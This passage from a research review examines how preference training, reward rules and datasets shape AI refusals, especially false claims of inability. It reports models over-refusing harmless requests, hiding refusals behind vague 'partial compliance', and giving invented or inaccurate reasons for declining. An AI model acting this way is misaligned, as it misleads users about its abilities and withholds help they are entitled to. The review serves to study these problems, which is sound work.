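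Anthropic also scored replies for harmfulness on an absolute scale from 0 to 4, using a model trained on red-teamers' ratings of their own success. On this scale, the helpful-and-harmless model kept getting less harmful during training, so its falling Elo score probably reflected the raters' dislike of evasion rather than an increase in harm. The comparison with the earlier paper is less reliable, because Anthropic had also switched its workforce from Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk to a company called Surge AI, and had improved the underlying models.

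The new training method was a larger change. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful replies according to written principles, and a developer fine-tunes a fresh model on the results. Another model then compares pairs of replies using similar principles, and its judgements replace human ratings of harmlessness. Anthropic found the resulting assistant "virtually never evasive". All the models compared used the same prompts for reinforcement learning, which makes the comparison fairer. But the new assistant started from a model fine-tuned on the rewritten replies, while the older kind started from a plain pretrained network, so the improvement could have come from either the rewritten replies or the model's judgements.

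Replacing human raters didn't get rid of stock phrases. The new models, when trained for too long, added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to Anthropic's red-teaming prompts. One such line followed an answer to whether white people are superior to other races. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though Bai and colleagues judged this by reading samples rather than counting.

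The new assistant was supposed to explain its objections, but an explanation can be false. Bai and colleagues found that the model's criticisms of its own replies were often inaccurate or overstated, even though the rewritten replies were generally less harmful. A model can improve its behaviour while giving poor reasons for it. The researchers' tests of evasiveness didn't check whether the reason given in a refusal was the real one.

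### When the rules prescribe "I can't"

By 2024, OpenAI was experimenting with rules that specified how a refusal should sound. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) say that an ideal "hard refusal", meant for requests such as those for malware, contains only a short apology and a statement that the model can't comply. Under a simplified instruction, human raters would give this reply 7 points out of 7, take off a point for each fault, such as judgemental language, and give 1 point to a reply containing forbidden content.

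Mu and colleagues turned these instructions into a reward that a model could calculate. They wrote 21 simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", and a grading model estimated the probability that each one was true. The total reward was

R(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

p is the prompt, c is the reply, and R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness. Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities or a combination of them, and each w is a weight. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights so that ideal refusals scored above flawed refusals, and flawed refusals scored above forbidden content.

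An honest refusal such as "I won't write malware, because my rules forbid it" does badly under this scheme. It has no apology, mentions a policy (which the scheme lists as undesired) and includes an explanation, which the ideal refusal omits. It also says "won't", while the scheme requires a statement of inability, such as "I can't help with that". The grader might still accept "won't", but "can't" is the safest wording.

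In one of the paper's sample replies, a model trained only for helpfulness refused to explain how to make a bomb. It said that it "cannot and do not want to" provide the information, and that its role was to be useful and safe. Mu and colleagues labelled this a bad, judgemental refusal and gave "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request" as the ideal reply. The first reply was preachy, but it told the user that the model was unwilling, which the ideal reply did not.

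None of the 21 statements concerns whether a claimed inability is real. One penalises a false self-description, the claim to have human emotions, opinions or experiences, but a false "I don't have access to that" would pass. Still, the rules require only a bare refusal, not a false reason, though the "can't" in that refusal may mislead the user. Mu and colleagues also describe their policies as simplified examples, so we can't tell from the rules exactly what OpenAI used in its products.

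Their experiments do show how strongly such rules can affect wording. They counted how often a medium-sized model's replies to requests it should refuse had the complete ideal style:

| Training | Replies in the ideal style |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ideal refusals only | 56.2% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning for helpfulness | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with the rules, without example refusals | 61.7% |
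| Both example refusals and the rules | 76.7% |

The second row suggests that a refusal style learned only from examples may not last. Reinforcement learning eliminated it even though the ordinary reward model scored good refusals, bad refusals and forbidden content about alike, perhaps because that reward model gave higher scores to longer or warmer replies. The third row shows that a reward can teach a refusal style that the examples did not. In another test, a model trained on outdated safety data went from 0% to 75.2% when Mu and colleagues added the rules to its reward and changed nothing else. This is good evidence that a developer's choice of wording affects how the model refuses, and a rule that favoured false claims of inability would presumably teach the model to make them.

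The same paper gives the only explanation about rater data that a company tested by retraining. Mu and colleagues first trained a comparison model on human safety ratings, and it refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation. They found that only a third of the harmless requests in the ratings had a refusal marked as bad. Across the safety data, refusals marked as good outnumbered those marked as bad three to one. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set, but that was enough to make the model score refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers.

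To correct this, for each harmless request in the safety data, they replaced one of the weaker replies with a refusal from a list of about 50 they had written. The retrained model no longer refused everything, but it still refused about 15% of harmless prompts in a human evaluation, compared with 3% for the model trained with the rules. When a user asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, the retrained model replied, "I am sorry, but I can't assist with that request."

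OpenAI had asked for varied replies to each prompt but hadn't said how many should be refusals, so this could happen without any individual rater making a mistake. The case shows that a gap in instructions can cause false refusals on a large scale. It leaves open whether a similar gap could cause false reasons for refusing, because the correction changed how often refusals lost but not their content.

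### Rewarding an explanation

In 2025 OpenAI began to reward the explanations that the 2024 rules had discouraged. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model learns to answer in full, give only general and safe information, or decline politely with a brief reason and useful alternatives.

In reinforcement learning, each reply receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

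r = h · s

A dangerous reply with s = 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because its h is low. A refusal can raise h by offering alternatives and by being "transparent" and "well-reasoned".

In the paper's example of the change, a user asked for the electrical details needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 wrote in its private reasoning, "Under policy we must refuse," but told the user only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." GPT-5, given a more neutrally worded version of the request, reasoned that the details could help someone build an explosive device. It gave the user a matching reason, that such guidance "could enable harmful or unsafe use," and suggested licensed professionals and official standards.

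The reward doesn't guarantee this match. Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final reply, not on the private reasoning. Suppose a bare refusal to recite some lyrics has h = 0.1, and a refusal that cites copyright has h = 0.6. A refusal that falsely blames a missing lyrics database would also get 0.6 if the scoring model found it equally clear and plausible. With s = 1 for all three, the false explanation gets six times the reward of the bare refusal. These numbers are invented, but they show how rewarding a model for giving reasons could also give it more opportunities to give false ones.

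Yuan and colleagues tested the method more carefully than Anthropic had tested its own. They trained two models that differed only in their safety training and compared them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT conversations. On malicious requests, the new method raised the helpfulness of safe replies by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from the scale, on which a hard refusal scores 1, general safety guidance 2, and concrete alternatives 3. But human reviewers, who compared pairs of replies without that scale or OpenAI's policy, also found the new model more helpful in 53% of cases and the old one in 30%, and rated both about equally safe.

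This is strong evidence that people find explained refusals and partial answers more useful. It shows little about honesty, because the reviewers judged safety, helpfulness and the balance between them, but did not judge whether a stated reason was true.

### What the current policies require

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish general honesty rules that cover false reasons more directly than the training papers do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) bans intentional untruths by default, and a made-up reason for refusing clearly breaks that rule. A stock phrase that the model repeats from its training data might not break it, because it needn't involve intent. The section on capabilities and limits that OpenAI added in August 2026 seems, from its heading, to address such cases more directly.

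*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, reports that "Do not lie" was a user-level rule in the February 2025 edition, so instructions from a developer building on the model could override it. This fits OpenAI's example of a company whose bot says it doesn't know whether it runs on GPT-4.

OpenAI doesn't require the model to explain each refusal, as its approved reply to a request for lyrics shows. OpenAI says it provides transparency mainly by publishing its rules, and discloses more when it adapts a model's behaviour further, for example because of local laws. A user who wants to know why ChatGPT declined may therefore have to look for the reason in the Model Spec.

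The passage on declining that thezvi quotes from Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, also contains a rule about partial help. Claude should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short, and must not hand over deliberately weaker work while implying that it can do no better. Doing so would be a false claim of inability, even though Claude hasn't refused. The passage doesn't discuss false reasons for an open refusal, such as "I don't know that song", but these fall under the constitution's general standards of honesty, which Anthropic describes as high. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, but says they should never conflict with the constitution, so a guideline on polite wording shouldn't justify a false excuse.

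| Source | Does it rule out a false reason? | Can the model keep its reason private? |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, *Constitutional AI* | No, it targets evasiveness | No, the model should explain its objection |
| Mu and colleagues | No | Yes, and citing a policy counts against it |
| Yuan and colleagues | Not explicitly | Yes, but an explanation earns more |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Yes, if the untruth is intentional | Yes |
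| Anthropic, January 2026 | Yes, through its general honesty standards | Yes, if it is open about declining |

A published rule affects a model only if training enforces it. Anthropic says that its constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Model Spec its formal framework for model behaviour. The safe-completions paper describes training on safety policies in more detail. A model reads the relevant policy and writes its reasoning and an answer, and OpenAI then trains on that text with the policy removed from the prompt. A second model with access to the policy filters out unsafe answers. Checking whether a stated inability is real would require a further step.

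### Pay, speed and checking

Raters' working conditions could also affect refusals. A rater paid for each comparison loses money by stopping to check a claim, and one who fears a bad review may choose the most cautious reply. But in these papers, OpenAI and Anthropic attribute hedging, evasion and over-refusal to their instructions to raters and the make-up of their data. They don't link pay, time limits or reviews to these problems, or to disclaimers such as "As an AI language model".

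Anthropic found it easier to encourage high-quality work on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where it paid per task. Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it. When some models responded more slowly, workers pointed out the problem and Bai and colleagues raised the pay, so the researchers evidently knew that time mattered to people paid per task.

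Companies varied in how they checked the ratings. Anthropic spot-checked its workers' writing but not their choices between replies, and later found that the workers agreed with its own researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but to save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons. By 2024, according to Mu and colleagues, good data collection involved auditing a sample of labels each week and writing new instructions where the audits exposed gaps. In one experiment, some raters had favoured replies that gave people at risk of self-harm a US hotline number, which would have been useless to users elsewhere.

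OpenAI also surveyed its InstructGPT raters. Of the 19 who replied, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and none disagreed, and all 19 said the instructions were clear. This is some evidence against confused or resentful workers having caused the model's hedging, though fewer than half of the contractors replied and the unhappy ones may not have answered. If the OpenAI researchers' suspicion is right, the raters understood the instruction to reward humility and followed it too closely.

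## Experiments on how people and reward models judge refusals

OpenAI and Anthropic both suspected that their raters had rewarded caution too much. But outside experiments suggest that people don't like caution in general. When they compare replies, they mostly choose against refusals and disclaimers, and a refusal lowers ratings more than a factual error does. The refusals they dislike least include replies that hide the refusal or invent a reason for it.

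### Refusals lose most comparisons

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how different faults in a text affect the overall quality score people give it. They gathered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers marked which of ten faults each text had. A second group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for quality, using whatever standards they thought important. A regression estimated how much each fault lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

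Refusals are also easier to spot than factual errors. Agreement among workers was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. The tasks were ordinary writing jobs, so a model that said it couldn't do one was probably wrong about its own abilities, and the raters penalized it. But they may have penalized the missing text rather than the false claim. The list of faults had an entry for offering to do things a chatbot can't do, such as making a phone call, but none for denying an ability the model has.

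People vote against refusals of their own requests too. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request, read replies from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier was 88% accurate on a test set. A refusal counted as "ethical" if the model declined for reasons such as harm, law or propriety, and as "technical" if it cited a limitation, such as having no access to current prices. Replies that raised the same concerns but still attempted an answer counted as disclaimers.

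The table shows the share of comparisons each kind of reply won, first according to the users' votes and then according to two language models that judged the same pairs.

| Reply | Users | GPT-4o as judge | Llama 3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 46% | 49% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 43% | 44% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 31% | 27% |
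| Technical refusal | 16% | 27% | 24% |

Boilerplate such as "As an AI language model" didn't help replies win votes. The 38% win rate for ethical disclaimers is that high partly because some of them competed with outright refusals. Against ordinary answers, they won only 27% of the time. After adjusting for the models involved and the length of the replies, Pasch found that an ethical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by 7 percentage points and a technical one by 10. A reward model trained on these votes would discourage such phrases. If preference training did spread them, it probably used a different kind of judgement.

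The gap between the two kinds of refusal is more relevant to false reasons for refusing. Users were about twice as likely to prefer a refusal that blamed a limitation as one made on ethical grounds. If that held for two refusals of the same request, voters would be rewarding "I don't have access to that" over "I won't, because it could cause harm", whichever was true. The votes don't show whether it would hold, because the requests differed. Someone who asks for today's gold price may accept that a chatbot can't look it up, while someone who wanted an edgy joke may resent a lecture. The refusals were also labeled by their wording and context, not by what the model could do. A false "I don't have access" therefore counts as technical, and "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" counts as ethical if the question was about hacking, even though it gives no reason.

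The two model judges rated ethical refusals more favourably than technical ones, whereas users did the opposite. A developer who replaces human raters with a model could therefore change which excuse training favours. However, the win rates overstate GPT-4o's leniency, because ethical refusals lost about as often when it judged (50% of comparisons) as when users did (51%). Their higher win rate with GPT-4o mostly reflects fewer ties, which made up 19% of its verdicts on these refusals and 41% of the users'.

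Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, accounted for differences between requests by using the randomness in chat models, which sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did after refusals and answers in two public collections of chat logs, including only requests that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky. Refusals made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message in seven of the 13 combinations of model and collection that had enough data, and had no clear effect in the other six.

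This measures behaviour rather than opinion, so it is a useful check on the votes, but sending another message doesn't always mean the user is content. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate was positive but very uncertain, and Kireyev attributes it to persistent users who retried the request. The analysis also treats all refusals the same, whatever their wording.

### Which refusals people mind least

In a 2024 study by Wester, Schrills and colleagues, "As an AI language model, I cannot", about 105 people rated what they read on numerical scales, according to Kireyev. Li and colleagues report that people often found brief denials more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant, than informative or redirecting ones. Longer ethical refusals also did better in the Chatbot Arena votes, where an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a 9-point higher chance of winning. Length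 made no clear difference to technical refusals, perhaps because users can already see the obstacle from a short one such as "I don't have real-time data".

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted three of Wester's styles: a direct refusal ("I can't answer that"), a refusal with a reason, and a redirection to a safer topic. They added full compliance and what they call partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail. Their 480 participants, all in the United States, each rated eight replies on 7-point scales. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. Before reading each reply, the participant received a request and a motive for making it. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people.

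Participants liked full compliance best, even when they were playing someone with a bad motive. Partial compliance came second and lowered ratings less than half as much as direct refusals did. Redirections and refusals that gave reasons came next, and direct refusals came last.

Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a deliberately vague or incomplete reply without explicit refusal statements, and write that it creates "an illusion of compliance". A user who asks how a particular scam works and gets generalities may wrongly conclude that the model knows nothing more specific. Yet participants rated partial compliance above direct refusal on every positive measure, including transparency, although of the two, only direct refusal made clear that the model was declining. Raters see only the reply, so asking them to reward transparency may not stop them from rewarding a hidden refusal.

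*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how people judge a refusal that gives a false reason. The researchers showed 599 people 18 factual questions each, with replies prepared in advance. Some replies were correct and some contained invented errors. In four of the five groups, either two or four of the 18 replies were refusals, worded "I'm unable to answer that question." Two of those groups also saw a reason, either that the system hadn't found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

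These reasons were untrue. Nahar and colleagues had assigned them, no system had searched for an answer and failed to find one, and the researchers had a verified correct answer to every question. When refusals were rare, adding a reason raised people's satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When there were four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. It made no difference which of the two reasons people saw.

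Readers can prefer a refusal with an invented reason to a bare one, at least when they can't check the reason and don't see many such refusals. The experiment didn't include refusals that gave a true reason, such as "I've been told not to answer this one", so it can't show whether people would have preferred those.

The same participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. On the 5-point scale, average satisfaction was about 1.9 points higher for answers than for refusals, and about 0.75 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for rewarding guesses over "I don't know". Ratings from people like these would also push a model toward guessing. Participants judged the answers of a system that sometimes refused to be no more accurate than those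 of a system that never did.

### Hedged answers

Unlike a refusal, a hedged response still gives the user an answer. But a model that hedges about something it knows well understates its knowledge, as InstructGPT did with the pumpkin, so it matters whether raters and reward models encourage such hedging.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked for the stage of training at which models become overconfident. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the pretrained and fine-tuned versions used more hedges, such as "I think it's", than expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's". The version trained with human feedback did the reverse. The researchers then gave an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project questions about capital cities, each paired with only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

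By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings predicts that raters would choose the plain one 361 times as often as the hedged one. The preference data behind the reward model shows a much weaker effect. In four datasets of human and synthetic comparisons, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so raters slightly disfavored hedges without favoring confidence. This small preference in the data may have become a large gap in the scores. The test is unusual, however, because its replies stop before giving an answer, and the reward model may have had little training on such fragments.

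Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAssistant model and four more recent ones on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer without this hedge to a wrong answer with it. When the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

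Fein and colleagues reduced this bias against hedged answers without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations for hedged answers and for plain ones, took the difference between the two averages as a direction, and removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. Each reward model then scored plain wording higher on questions where it could already rank the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where it couldn't. The reward models evidently held some information about their own uncertainty, which the bias had masked. However, the chat model being trained may have more or less knowledge than the reward model, so its uncertainty may differ.

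People also misjudge cautious text. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer in an uncertain and defensive way, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Excluding refusals, crowdworkers found more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers' careful check found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The instruction did not reduce the models' abilities, but it raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so it made the models refuse tasks they could do.

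These results suggest that ordinary preference data should discourage false claims of ignorance, at least when they are phrased as hedges. Both tests of reward models compared ways of introducing an answer, so they don't show whether the data also discourages a flat "I don't know".

### Why raters sometimes reward evasion

These results can mostly be reconciled with Anthropic's report that crowdworkers rewarded evasiveness, because the studies differed in what raters had to judge, which requests they saw, and which responses they compared with the refusals.

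| Source | Question put to people | Requests | Alternative to refusing | How refusals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | How good is this text? | Harmless writing tasks | A finished text | Lowered the score most |
| Pasch | Which reply do you prefer? | Whatever users typed | Another model's reply | Usually lost or tied |
| Nahar and colleagues | How satisfied are you? | Factual questions | A right or wrong answer | Came last |
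| Bai and colleagues, first assistant | Which reply is more harmful? | Attempts to provoke harm | Often a harmful reply | Favoured in training |

Anthropic's red-teamers judged which reply did less harm. A refusal ranks near the top by that measure, though it would rank near the bottom if the question were which reply helped more. The red-teamers' choices could therefore favour evasive replies even if they disliked such replies as much as everyone else does.

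The Chatbot Arena votes give a rough idea of how much depends on the request alone. When OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a request as unsafe, ethical refusals won 11% of the time, compared with 7% for other requests. For requests about illegal activity, they won 15%, lost 34% and tied the rest. People are more forgiving when there is a good reason to refuse, but refusals still lost more often than they won, so the question put to the rater probably explains a good part of the difference. The choice of raters may also contribute, since Arena users typed the requests themselves and presumably wanted answers, while red-teamers were paid to try to elicit harmful responses. A clean test would show the same pairs of responses to the same kind of rater and change only the question.

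Reward models' preferences also depend on the request. Zheng and colleagues tested their five styles of reply on five widely used reward models and on GPT-4o acting as a judge. When they added a malicious motive to a harmless-looking request, most evaluators switched from favouring full or partial compliance to direct refusals and refusals with reasons. Several ranked the direct refusal first. Partial compliance, which people minded least, was often ranked lowest of the four ways of not fully complying. The evaluators' rankings also differed from each other. On requests that look harmful, two gave full compliance the highest score whatever the motive.

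Some reward models favour a stock refusal when the request comes with a bad motive, and can score "I can't answer that" above a refusal that gives a reason. This doesn't show that they favour untrue reasons, because the comparison varied the style of the refusal and not its truth.

### What reward-model benchmarks test

Before using a reward model, developers can check it on public benchmarks that include tests of refusals. The best known is *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which pairs each request with a better and a worse reply. The reward model scores the two replies separately and passes the item if the better one scores higher.

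RewardBench has 740 safety items. The cautious reply is the right choice in 490 of them: 200 pair a refusal with dangerous or offensive text, and 290 come from two collections of requests that a model should decline. The other 250 are harmless requests that contain alarming words, for which the reward model should prefer an answer. A reward model that always preferred the cautious reply would score 66%, and one that always preferred compliance would score 34%, so the benchmark can expose either bias. The best open reward model in the 2024 paper scored 92.2%.

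To score 100%, a reward model needs to recognise which requests are harmful and which replies are cautious. It never has to choose between two refusals, so the correct choices would be the same even if every refusal gave a false reason.

*RM-Bench* (2024) has a similar design. For harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the better replies, which were included only if they refused. For harmless requests, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the better reply gives a detailed answer and the worse one refuses. Again, the reason given for a refusal doesn't affect which reply counts as better.

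Instructions for language models that act as judges can also leave out whether the reason given for a refusal is true. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes one set of instructions for requests that should be answered and another for requests that should be refused. The first tells the judge to check factual correctness. The second requires an immediate and unambiguous refusal, no unsafe detail and a "brief rationale", but doesn't require the rationale to be true. A judge following the second set could prefer "I can't, because I have no access to that information" to a bare refusal even if the refusing model had the information.

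A high score on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, can reveal little about whether a reward model favors honest wording. In the work by Fein and colleagues, the reward model that led the benchmark's rankings at the time was one of the five that preferred wrong answers stated without hedging to hedged ones. Removing biases of this kind did not significantly lower accuracy on the benchmark, so a reward model can score about equally well with or without them.

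To test for false inability claims, a benchmark needs the same words to be true for one model and false for another. Suppose a developer's instructions forbid opening links to gambling sites and list the model's tools. A user sends such a link, and the reward model compares two replies:

- A: "I can open links, but I'm not allowed to open that one."
- B: "I have no way of opening links."

The item comes in two versions that differ only in whether the list of tools includes a browser. With a browser, A is honest and B is a false claim of inability. Without one, B is honest and A is false.

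Each reply is right in one version of the item and wrong in the other, so a reward model gains nothing by judging replies on length, politeness or tone. A reward model that always prefers the softer reply, B, gets one version right and would score 50% under ordinary scoring. If an item counts as passed only when both versions are right, this reward model scores zero and random guessing scores 25%. A reward model that isn't given the list of tools also scores zero, because it has to rank the replies the same way both times.

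Claims about knowledge are harder to test this way. To check "I don't know that song", the developer would have to replace the list of tools with a record of whether a particular model can recite the song, and rebuild the test for each new model.

Human raters could take the same test, with only some of them shown the list of tools. The results would show whether people choose the true reply when they can check it, and which wording they prefer when they can't.

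## What refusals in public training datasets look like

Models learn refusal wording from example replies as well as from raters, and many open models train on public datasets. Researchers who read some of these datasets found many refusals that give no reason, and readers often disagreed about why the model had declined. In one widely used preference dataset, nearly half of the replies counted as harmless fail to answer. None of the researchers tested whether claims of inability would be true of the models later trained on them.

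### Fourteen reasons for refusing

Von Recum and colleagues sort replies into 16 categories, 14 of which are reasons for refusing. The other two are for replies that don't refuse at all and for tasks such as translation, which a model may carry out on text the user supplies. The table lists the 14 reasons, with shortened examples from the paper's definitions.

| Category | Example request | Example reply |
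|---|---|---|
| **Should not** | | |
| Developer's instructions | The full text of a book, which the developer has ruled out | "Sorry, I can't help with that" |
| Law | Tips for getting away with shoplifting | "I can't help with that" |
| Dangerous information | How to create a dangerous virus | "Sorry, I can't help with that" |
| Intellectual property | The lyrics to a song | "Sorry, I can't help with that" |
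| Privacy | A mayor's personal phone number | Can't help find personal contact details |
| Explicit or offensive content | A sex scene on a train | "Sorry, I can't help with that" |
| **Cannot** | | |
| Modality | Draw a cat | "As an AI text model, I cannot draw pictures" |
| Skill | Multiply 987,654 by 123,456 | Can't do such large multiplications accurately |
| Knowledge cutoff | The winner of the 2025 World Series | No information after an update in 2023 |
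| Unknown to anyone | The size of one of John F. Kennedy's toes | Generally unknown |
| Training data limits | The model number of a particular MacBook | No access to specific model numbers |
| Missing context | The nearest restaurant | Needs the user's location |
| Missing identity | The model's favourite colour | An AI has no personal preferences |
| Invalid premise | The Pope of Maxvorstadt | There is no such pope |

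Five of the six "should not" categories have almost the same example reply. Someone who saw only that reply couldn't tell a copyright refusal from one about a virus, so the annotators had to work out the reason from the request. When a refusal gives no reason, the category they recorded is therefore a guess at why the model declined.

Most of the "cannot" examples state a reason, but the annotators didn't check whether it was true. So a false claim of inability gets the same label as a true one, as in Li and colleagues' scheme.

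Claims of ignorance were hard to sort, even setting aside whether they were true. To choose between "knowledge cutoff" and "training data limits", an annotator needs some idea of what the model's training text could have contained. It might have included a product's serial number, for example, but almost certainly not a user's private schedule. Developers rarely publish that text, so the annotators had to use their judgement.

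A request can also fall into more than one category. If a user asks a text-only model for an obscene picture, the model can't make it and shouldn't. "I can't make images" would be true, but the user might conclude that the same model with an image tool would have made the picture.

### How the search worked

Von Recum and colleagues began with a small set of refusals that they had found by hand and with a language model. They converted every example in the datasets into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then combined the embeddings of the known refusals into one, for instance by averaging them, looked for other examples close to it, and had a language model check the best candidates. They added those that passed to the known refusals and repeated the search for a fixed number of rounds.

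This method efficiently finds refusals in a huge collection, but it favours those that resemble refusals already found, so it would probably miss unusual wording. The researchers also left out replies that don't do the task but never openly decline it.

| Source | Contents | Refusals found |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users' conversations with many chat models | 4,894 |
| OpenOrca | OpenAI models' replies to a collection of tasks | 1,315 |
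| Natural Instructions | Language tasks with written instructions | 1,182 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT conversations that users shared | 884 |
| Alpaca | Requests and replies generated by an OpenAI model | 120 |
| Dolly | Requests and replies written by Databricks employees | 27 |

These counts add up to 8,422, but the paper gives the total as 8,650. An earlier workshop abstract by von Recum and colleagues mentions "over 8,400" examples, so the counts may date from that version.

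The counts don't measure refusal rates, because the datasets differ enormously in size and the search kept only the best candidates in each round, so it may have missed most of the refusals in a large collection. Some developers also remove refusals from public datasets to train models that refuse less. About 86% of the refusals in this sample come from the four collections of model-written replies, so a developer who trains on them is copying older models' descriptions of themselves.

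GPT-4o suggested a category for each refusal, and one of eight annotators then checked it. 72.4% of the examples ended up with a single category, but the reasons for refusal may be less clear than they look, because GPT-4o suggested only one category each time and annotators got credit for the number of examples they finished, not the number of labels they added. Annotators could state how confident they were, but they rarely changed the default of 100.

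### When four people read the same refusal

In a stricter test, four annotators each labelled the same 501 refusals without seeing GPT-4o's suggestions or one another's labels. All four agreed on one category in 27% of cases. In 10.2%, they chose four or more different categories between them. Von Recum and colleagues write that in many of these cases the model had replied vaguely and had not explained in detail why it refused.

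The 27% includes only refusals for which all four annotators chose exactly the same categories, and each annotator could choose more than one. If all four chose "law" and one of them added "privacy", the case didn't count as unanimous. In more than 70% of cases, at least three of the four chose the same category. Language models did worse. When GPT-4o had to pick one category for each of the 501 refusals, it matched the annotators' majority 51.1% of the time.

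To judge whether a refusal is honest, a rater first needs to know what reason it gives. If a user asks for song lyrics and the model replies, "Sorry, I can't help with that," one rater may take this to mean that a copyright rule applies and call it honest. Another may take it to mean that the model doesn't have the lyrics and call it false. They would disagree even if both knew exactly what the model could do. Developers could ask raters to write down the reason they think the reply gives before they rate whether it is true.

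The experiment doesn't show how common such disagreements are in ordinary data. To get a varied sample, the researchers mapped the refusals by their embeddings and picked some from each region. This favoured unusual cases over the clusters of near-identical refusals, which are easier to label. Some disagreements also weren't errors, since several categories can fit the same refusal.

The annotators also had an easier task than judging honesty, because they didn't have to decide whether a reason was true, but they had to make finer distinctions than honesty requires. Most of the mix-ups the researchers single out are between similar categories, such as copyright and law, or knowledge cutoff and training data limits. People may be better at telling "cannot" from "should not" than at naming the exact category.

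Raters who compare replies disagree about refusals too. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two preference datasets. Raters often disagreed about refusals based on safety or the model's capabilities, including when both replies were refusals. The public version of one dataset, HelpSteer2, leaves out examples with high disagreement. This makes the labels more consistent but, like Anthropic's decision to discard weak preferences, probably also removes many comparisons between two refusals.

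### What counts as harmless in Anthropic's dataset

Anthropic released the ratings behind its early assistant as the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the "harmless" part in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. For this part, red-teamers picked the more harmful of two replies, and training favoured the other. The researchers read 400 conversations to develop categories, then labelled a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 favoured replies by hand.

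Only 11.8% of the replies were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 43.7% were harmful and counted as the better reply only because the alternative was worse. In the remaining 44.5%, the model failed to perform. It produced nonsense, repeated the question, asked for more information, or said that it didn't know or didn't understand.

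Bai and colleagues had already said that their data contained few well-explained refusals. The audit found some replies in that data that look like false claims of inability. In one conversation, a user asked for "the gayest thing you've ever seen". The favoured reply explained what the user meant by the word, then said, "I'm sorry, I still don't understand the question." A model trained on this reply learns to claim confusion about a question it has just interpreted.

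It is unclear how many of the replies do this, because the 44.5% includes nonsense and repeated questions, and some of the early models' confusion was probably real. The individual labels are also uncertain, as agreement was only moderate when the researchers labelled 400 examples a second time (0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The overall proportions hardly changed, though, with 184 replies labelled unhelpful in one round and 183 in the other.

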